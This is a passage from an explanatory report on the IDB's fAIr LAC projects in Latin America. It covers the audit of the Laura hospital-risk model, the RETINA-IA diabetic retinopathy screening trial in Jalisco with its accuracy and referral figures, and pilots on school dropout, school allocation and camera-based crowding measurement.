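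Eticas Research and Consulting audited the system and explains it in the IDB's *Robô Laura* (2021). Laura uses vital signs such as temperature and blood pressure, together with age, sex, room, ward and length of stay. Its general model was trained on data from about 121,000 stays in six hospitals. It predicts death in hospital as a proxy for clinical deterioration more broadly. The developers discarded data from the last 12 hours before the outcome and used five sets of vital signs from the 24 hours before that. Staff see whether a patient's risk is high, medium or low, and each hospital's medical team helps choose the threshold for a high-risk alert.

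Laura had done well in earlier research. Eticas cites a 2020 study in which the best machine-learning model scored 0.961, compared with 0.697 for a standard hospital warning score, on a common measure of how well a system ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The evidence that Laura improved care was weaker. In a study of 60 patients at one hospital, the average time to attend to a patient fell from 305 to 280 minutes after the hospital started using Laura, but how soon patients got antibiotics did not change significantly. None of the earlier studies had tested whether Laura worked equally well for different groups.

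Eticas therefore compared predicted risk with observed risk, and compared rates of missed cases, by sex, age and the two combined. It also interviewed developers and hospital staff, and examined usability and the handling of personal data. The audit covered version 1.0 of the application, from 2017.

In its summary, the IDB reports that users found Laura easy to work with and that its privacy policy was complete and well structured. It also reports that the company had not explained the model's limits well enough to users, particularly its effects on different groups, and that the model predicted less well for younger women, even though the data contained a larger share of younger women than of younger men.

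This second finding complicates the usual advice to collect more data on the group for which a model does badly, because younger women were not scarce in the data. Deaths among them may have been too few, since young patients seldom die in hospital and a model that predicts death needs examples of it. The problem could also lie in the vital signs or in how staff recorded them. How much the problem matters for patients depends on the size of the gap, which the summary does not give.

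The IDB says the results showed Laura's team what to improve. It does not say whether the team made the changes or whether anyone tested the system again. More broadly, it recommends repeating such audits periodically and requiring them for systems that directly affect people's welfare.

The audit shows that such an examination can find a fault that did not show in good overall scores. It is weaker evidence that a ministry could do the same with the box alone, because a specialist firm did the work and Laura's makers were allies of fAIr LAC who had volunteered. The audit came out in December 2021, three months before the guide, so it did not test the finished guide. It may have influenced the guide, since Eticas had taken part in early discussions about the guide.

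### Voluntary tools or binding rules

All of these tools are voluntary. The founding note defends self-regulation as a first step for companies. That is reasonable despite companies' mixed incentives, because a government that legislates before it understands a technology may write bad rules.

The case for a voluntary approach is much less convincing for public agencies. A government can instruct its own ministries without waiting for the industry to agree, and people who depend on a benefit cannot get it from another ministry. Aránguiz Villagrán points to Canada, which has had a directive on automated decisions in government since 2019. He considers moving from voluntary audits to a structured policy or general regulation one of the challenges facing the public sector.

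Human-rights groups want the obligations to begin earlier and to include public participation. Artículo 19 (2025), a free-expression organisation, argues that state algorithms without meaningful transparency and citizen participation threaten democratic governance and the legitimacy of decisions. It derives states' duties from inter-American human-rights standards and says they apply from when an agency considers whether an algorithm is appropriate until it evaluates the results. R3D adds that trade secrets and intellectual property can limit transparency in practice, and that some systems are incompatible with human rights by design, so documenting them would not make them acceptable.

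The box is weakest on participation. fAIr LAC's *Glossary* (2022) defines algorithmic bias as a model repeatedly producing results that its developers and trainers consider undesirable. A result that harms rural families but doesn't trouble the developers would not count. Under the data science checklist, the team chooses a definition of fairness with experts and decision-makers, with no mention of the people affected. Aránguiz Villagrán goes further, saying that the public should be able to dispute the use of a system and that agencies should not keep evidence of discrimination confidential. But his guide also allows audits whose results only the agency sees, and an agency that ignores his advice on disclosure faces no penalty.

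Agencies would still need the tools under binding rules, because a law that requires fair algorithms does not show an official how to find the missing rural pupils. An agency without the skills to look for them may simply file the right forms. The guide describes ten kinds of staff whom an auditor might need to consult, from a privacy chief to a data engineer, and many local governments will have few of them.

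Public institutions in Chile have developed the work further. With IDB Lab's support, researchers at a Chilean university and the government's Digital Government Division wrote a guide to formulating data science projects ethically, according to the OECD's *Guía Formulación ética de proyectos de ciencia de datos*. Chile's research agency funded a second phase, which began in July 2023. By then the bank was no longer formally involved, according to Índice Latam's *Ethical algorithms*, but it continued to support the project through fAIr LAC. The team has since released a transparency report card and a tool for measuring bias, both for public-sector systems.

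It is harder to tell how widely agencies use the box itself, because fAIr LAC's overview includes testimonial videos but no count of the agencies that have completed a self-assessment or an audit. The IDB's *Responsible AI Toolkit* page now offers a version of the technical manual that people can browse online. This makes the advice easier to find, but an agency can still launch a system without reading it.

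## What did the pilot projects test, and what did they find?

The best-documented fAIr LAC pilot is RETINA-IA, which tested AI screening for diabetic retinopathy in three public health centres in and around Guadalajara, the capital of Jalisco. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina for years before a patient notices anything. Doctors can treat the damage with lasers, injections or surgery if they find it in time, but late treatment may not save the patient's sight.

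Enrique Cortés of Tec de Monterrey told the news site Salud Digital that the state health ministry chose diabetic retinopathy because it often causes no symptoms and specialists are scarce. Mexico has 42.5 ophthalmologists per million people, compared with 105.5 in Spain, and none of them work in the public clinics where most patients are first seen. *Implementación de inteligencia artificial para mejorar la atención de la retinopatía diabética* (Tejerina, Pérez Cuevas and García Castro, 2023), the IDB's case study of the trial, reports that only 6% of Mexico's diabetic patients are referred to an ophthalmologist, although they should have an eye examination at least once a year.

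C Minds had no documented task in the trial. Tejerina and colleagues name it only as one of the four partners that set up the Jalisco hub. Vocero's *Destacan resultados del proyecto Retina-IA* (2022) includes it in a list of a dozen participating bodies without specifying its role. It may have helped with training or ethics, which were its areas in the hub, but the trial's results were the work of others.

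### From photograph to referral

Planning began in July 2020, and the trial ran from August 2021 to March 2022. The team first tried to recruit patients from the health centres' own lists, but these were out of date. Doctors then told people about the trial through WhatsApp groups, phone calls, patient support groups and COVID-19 vaccination points. The participants were therefore people the doctors could reach who were willing to come, so they are a poor basis for estimating how common the disease is in the state.

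At the health centre, an optometrist photographed the patient's retinas in a darkened room. The optometrist took two photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula (the area of sharpest vision) and one on the optic nerve, according to *Design and Validation of a Responsible Artificial Intelligence-based System* (Moya-Sánchez, Sánchez-Perez and colleagues, 2025), a later study using the same images. The cameras were meant to work without eye drops, but at least 498 patients needed drops to widen their pupils.

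The photographs then went to the AI software and to ophthalmologists from the state's medical college, who agreed on a grade. Patients with severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced grades, got a referral to Guadalajara's Hospital Civil, as did patients whose photographs nobody could grade. The others stayed with their usual clinic. The project team helped arrange the hospital appointments and later checked whether patients had started treatment.

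According to Tejerina and colleagues, the state supplied its models to the project, but the health centres used EyeArt for patients' results instead. EyeArt is a commercial product authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, and it cost about 180 pesos ($9) per patient. The partners had publicised a different, locally built system. Tec de Monterrey's *Tec es referencia mundial al detectar retinopatía diabética con IA* credits that system to the university's professors and students, whereas the state government claims in its entry for IRCAI, an AI research centre linked to UNESCO, to have developed a very similar one.

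EyeArt also played a smaller part in patients' care than the name RETINA-IA suggests. The partners decided from the start that a specialist would confirm every result. They did not try giving patients the software's reading at the same appointment as the photographs until the last weeks.

### Safeguards added during the trial

Patients signed a consent form, and the health ministry's research ethics committee approved the protocol. After the trial had started, the team realised that the protocol did not settle who was legally responsible for the project, how the team would store the data, who would guard them, or how far the patients' consent extended. This was late to find such gaps for an initiative whose own guides start before an agency has any software.

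In response, the partners set up a committee of four experts in law, ethics, cybersecurity and governance, with a council of outside experts to consult on particular problems. On the committee's advice, the team restricted access to the database. It also mapped the security risks and rewrote the consent form, which had not covered using patients' data in future studies or to improve AI models.

The committee and council also wanted the team to record each patient's sex, which the doctors had not thought necessary. The team agreed, so Tejerina and colleagues could report that 66% of the patients were women. But they do not report EyeArt's errors separately for women and men, which would have been the most useful way to use the information.

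### What the trial found

The three centres screened 1,053 patients. Local reports on the August 2022 presentation of the results, including one by Jalisco TV, put the number of diagnoses at about 100, but the case study doesn't give that figure. Its table lists 168 patients with some degree of retinopathy, including 54 with the severe or proliferative form. The count closest to the reported number is the 118 patients with moderate or worse disease.

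The case study's figure for unrecognized eye conditions needs more caution. Tejerina and colleagues write that about 29% of the participants, roughly 306 people, had an eye condition without knowing it. Only 54 of them had severe or proliferative retinopathy. Most of the others had photographs that the specialists could not grade. An unreadable photograph is not a diagnosis, though it is a good reason to see a doctor, since a cataract may be the cause. A further 65 appear in a category for patients with a surgically removed eye, which they would certainly have known about.

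The number of unreadable cases is uncertain. The case study gives 187 in its table and 253 in its text, while Moya-Sánchez and colleagues count 249 of 1,046 patients as not fully gradable. Between a sixth and a quarter of patients therefore got no usable result, even with trained optometrists and eye drops.

The weakest step came after screening, when only 129 of the 241 patients with a referral went to the hospital. The other 112 had lost interest, moved, died or stayed away for other reasons. Tejerina and colleagues do not say how many of the 54 most serious cases went to the hospital or how many patients began treatment, so nobody can estimate how much sight the trial saved.

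The average time to deliver a diagnosis fell from 14 days to one or two. The case study attributes this to AI in its summary, but to the ophthalmologists' cooperation and the team's growing experience in its main text. Vocero also reports that patients normally wait at least three months to get from a health centre to a general hospital, and another four to six months to reach a specialised one. It gives an estimate that the project would cut the whole wait to one month. The trial had no comparison group, and it added staff, active recruitment and help with appointments along with the software, so it cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the other changes.

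### Why 96% accuracy says little

Salud Digital reported in 2022 that the project had classified images of healthy and ill patients with 96% accuracy. Tejerina and colleagues give no accuracy figure for EyeArt. They counted 306 patients who needed referral, including those without a gradable image, and EyeArt flagged 286 of them. It also flagged 190 of the 747 who did not need referral, so it was right for about 80% of patients.

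The 96% probably refers to the state's own model. Moya-Sánchez and colleagues, most of whom work for the Jalisco government, later compared a redesigned version of that model with EyeArt on the trial's images, and the redesigned model scored exactly 96%. The main comparison excluded unreadable cases and covered 797 patients, 54 of whom needed referral. The last row of this table is for a clinic that uses no software and refers nobody.

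| | Patients needing referral who were found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EyeArt | 53 of 54 | 181 of 743 | 98% | 76% | 77% |
| State's model | 49 of 54 | 28 of 743 | 91% | 96% | 96% |
| Refer nobody | 0 of 54 | 0 of 743 | 0% | 100% | 93% |

Sensitivity is the share of people needing referral whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people not needing referral whom it does not flag. Accuracy is as misleading here as it is for predicting school dropout, because few patients need referral. A test that referred nobody would be 93% accurate, well above EyeArt's accuracy.

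The choice between the two systems depends on how much harm each type of error does. The state's model missed four more patients with advanced disease than EyeArt but raised 153 fewer false alarms. Only 23% of the patients EyeArt flagged needed referral under Mexican guidelines, which is a heavy burden for a country short of ophthalmologists. Some of these false alarms may result from the guidelines' stricter definition of who needs referral, since other studies also include patients with moderate retinopathy. But only 64 patients had the moderate form, so the definition cannot explain most of the false alarms.

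EyeArt's flags alone would have sent 476 of the 1,053 patients to hospital, but the specialists' check cut that to 241. The software was also bad at telling the grades apart. It correctly labelled only 36% of the severe cases and 46% of the proliferative ones, although one purpose of using AI was to put the most serious patients first. The case study's summary nevertheless describes the software's classification of each grade as good.

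Moya-Sánchez and colleagues also checked their model for bias by sex and age and concluded that it was fair. In their data, however, the model's sensitivity to advanced disease differed by about 15 percentage points between patients under 60 and older ones. The model missed only five patients in total, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but five cases are also too few to show that the model is fair.

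### The projected return

The partners commissioned a cost-benefit study of extending the screening to seven health centres and a hypothetical group of 8,000 patients. It estimated extra costs of 34.2 million pesos and benefits of 324.6 million over ten years, or 9.5 pesos of benefit for each peso spent. About 95% of the benefits would come from higher productivity, because fewer people would lose their sight or have to care for someone who had.

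This return is a forecast, which the trial did not measure. It assumes that each centre can screen 1,040 people in six months, which is optimistic given that all three centres together screened 1,053 in eight months during the trial. The benefits also depend on patients getting treatment, and Tejerina and colleagues do not explain whether the calculation allows for the nearly half of referred patients who never reached the hospital. Screening could still be worth the money with much lower benefits.

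### What happened after March 2022

Before the trial, Cortés spoke of a "recipe" for going from three clinics to 300, and the team hoped to hand the work over to the health ministry within about nine months. At the results presentation, the partners still described expansion as a next step. Tejerina and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the work should continue after the pilot, and that expansion would require a public health policy and funding.

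There is no published evidence that the screening continued in the three centres or spread to others. The project had rented its cameras for the trial, and the state's IRCAI entry lists funding and personnel among its own system's needs. If the screening stopped, patients with a clear result in 2021 had to rely on the old referral system for their next examination.

The research did continue. The trial left 4,296 local images, each graded by three ophthalmologists, which are valuable because developers had trained the state's model on public images without demographic information. Moya-Sánchez and colleagues have published the redesigned model and its code, and have put a test version online where specialists can upload images and correct the results. The redesigned model is better, but it is not yet a service for patients.

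### School dropout and school places

There is far less evidence on the other pilots. In Jalisco, the state and Tec de Monterrey wanted to identify pupils likely to leave school. According to IDB's *School dropout*, only 84 of every 100 pupils who start secondary school in the state complete it. The team planned to define profiles of pupils at risk and then use AI to look for matching patterns in student records. Its main difficulty was getting access to the records, even though the state had been expected to open its data to the hub. fAIr LAC reports no working model or results.

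Uruguay had a similar plan, led by its digital agency, AGESIC. The proposed model would use information about pupils and what schools offer to predict who might drop out of secondary education. Pupils start falling behind early. fAIr LAC reports that 13.4% repeat the first grade and that, by the sixth grade, 29% are older than expected for their grade. Families, schools and local officials would get the information so that they could act on it. The IDB lists the use of the predictions and accountability for them among the main challenges, but gives no error rate or count of pupils helped.

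The project in Ecuador aimed to improve how pupils are assigned to schools. Some schools were overcrowded while others had empty places, and the country has two school calendars, one for the coast and the Galápagos and another for the highlands and the Amazon. IDB's *Student allocation to educational institutions* gives the aim as more balanced enrolment and a better match between families and schools. Such systems usually ask families to rank schools and then assign places according to published priorities, so the difficult ethical choices are made in setting those priorities. The bank's description does not list the priorities or say how many families got a school they wanted.

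In a closely related project, the Brazilian state of Pernambuco tested centralised digital admission in 16 municipalities before the 2021 school year. fAIr LAC does not say whether the project drew on Ecuador's, and gives no result for it either.

### Distancia2 and the cameras

The IDB's own Transport Division developed Distancia2 during the COVID-19 pandemic. It connects to a city's existing video cameras, detects people and estimates the distance between them. IDB's *Distancia2* explains that the platform calculates and stores measures such as the percentage of crowding, so that officials can see the days and times when people find it hardest to keep apart. fAIr LAC lists it as operating with 11 cameras in Buenos Aires and mentions talks about using it in other countries, including Bolivia and Brazil. fAIr LAC does not report whether crowding or infections fell.

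The privacy objection is that a camera network built or upgraded for one purpose can be used for another. For example, in March 2019, before the pandemic, the city of Buenos Aires announced a facial recognition system to find fugitives. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights organisation, describes it as an addition to an already extensive surveillance network. The courts later prohibited the system, but similar ones are spreading elsewhere in Argentina. Specialists quoted in *Reconocimiento facial* (2026) warn of unclear legal rules, opaque contracts and risks to privacy.

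These critics were writing about facial recognition, not Distancia2, which counts people without identifying them. The IDB responds to privacy concerns by saying that the information is completely anonymous and includes no personal data. That is a good answer for the counts but a less convincing one for the video, because an IDB article on the platform describes a web application that lets users view stored images. People may be recognisable in those images even if the software does not identify them. A city would need to decide who can see the images, how long to keep them and when to switch the system off.

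### Lessons and copies

fAIr LAC set two aims for its pilots: to record lessons, and to create conditions for others to scale up and copy the projects. RETINA-IA did well on the first. Tejerina and colleagues are frank about what went wrong, including slow decisions because nobody clearly ran the project's daily operations. The team also kept changing which data it collected, which made the results inconsistent. They advise future projects to sign agreements with every partner before starting, pay all staff a fixed salary instead of relying on interns and volunteers, and involve ethics experts from the first draft of the protocol.

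The school and distancing pilots have no comparable public account. That is a pity, even for a project that was only planned, because a ministry considering a dropout model could learn a lot from why Jalisco's team could not get the data.

On the second aim, no other government is confirmed to have copied any of these five projects. Ecuador and Pernambuco worked on the same problem, and Distancia2 was under discussion in several countries, but neither proves that a project was copied. The retinopathy model is now the easiest to reuse because its code is public. A health ministry that downloads it would still need cameras, optometrists and hospital appointments, and would have to persuade patients to attend.
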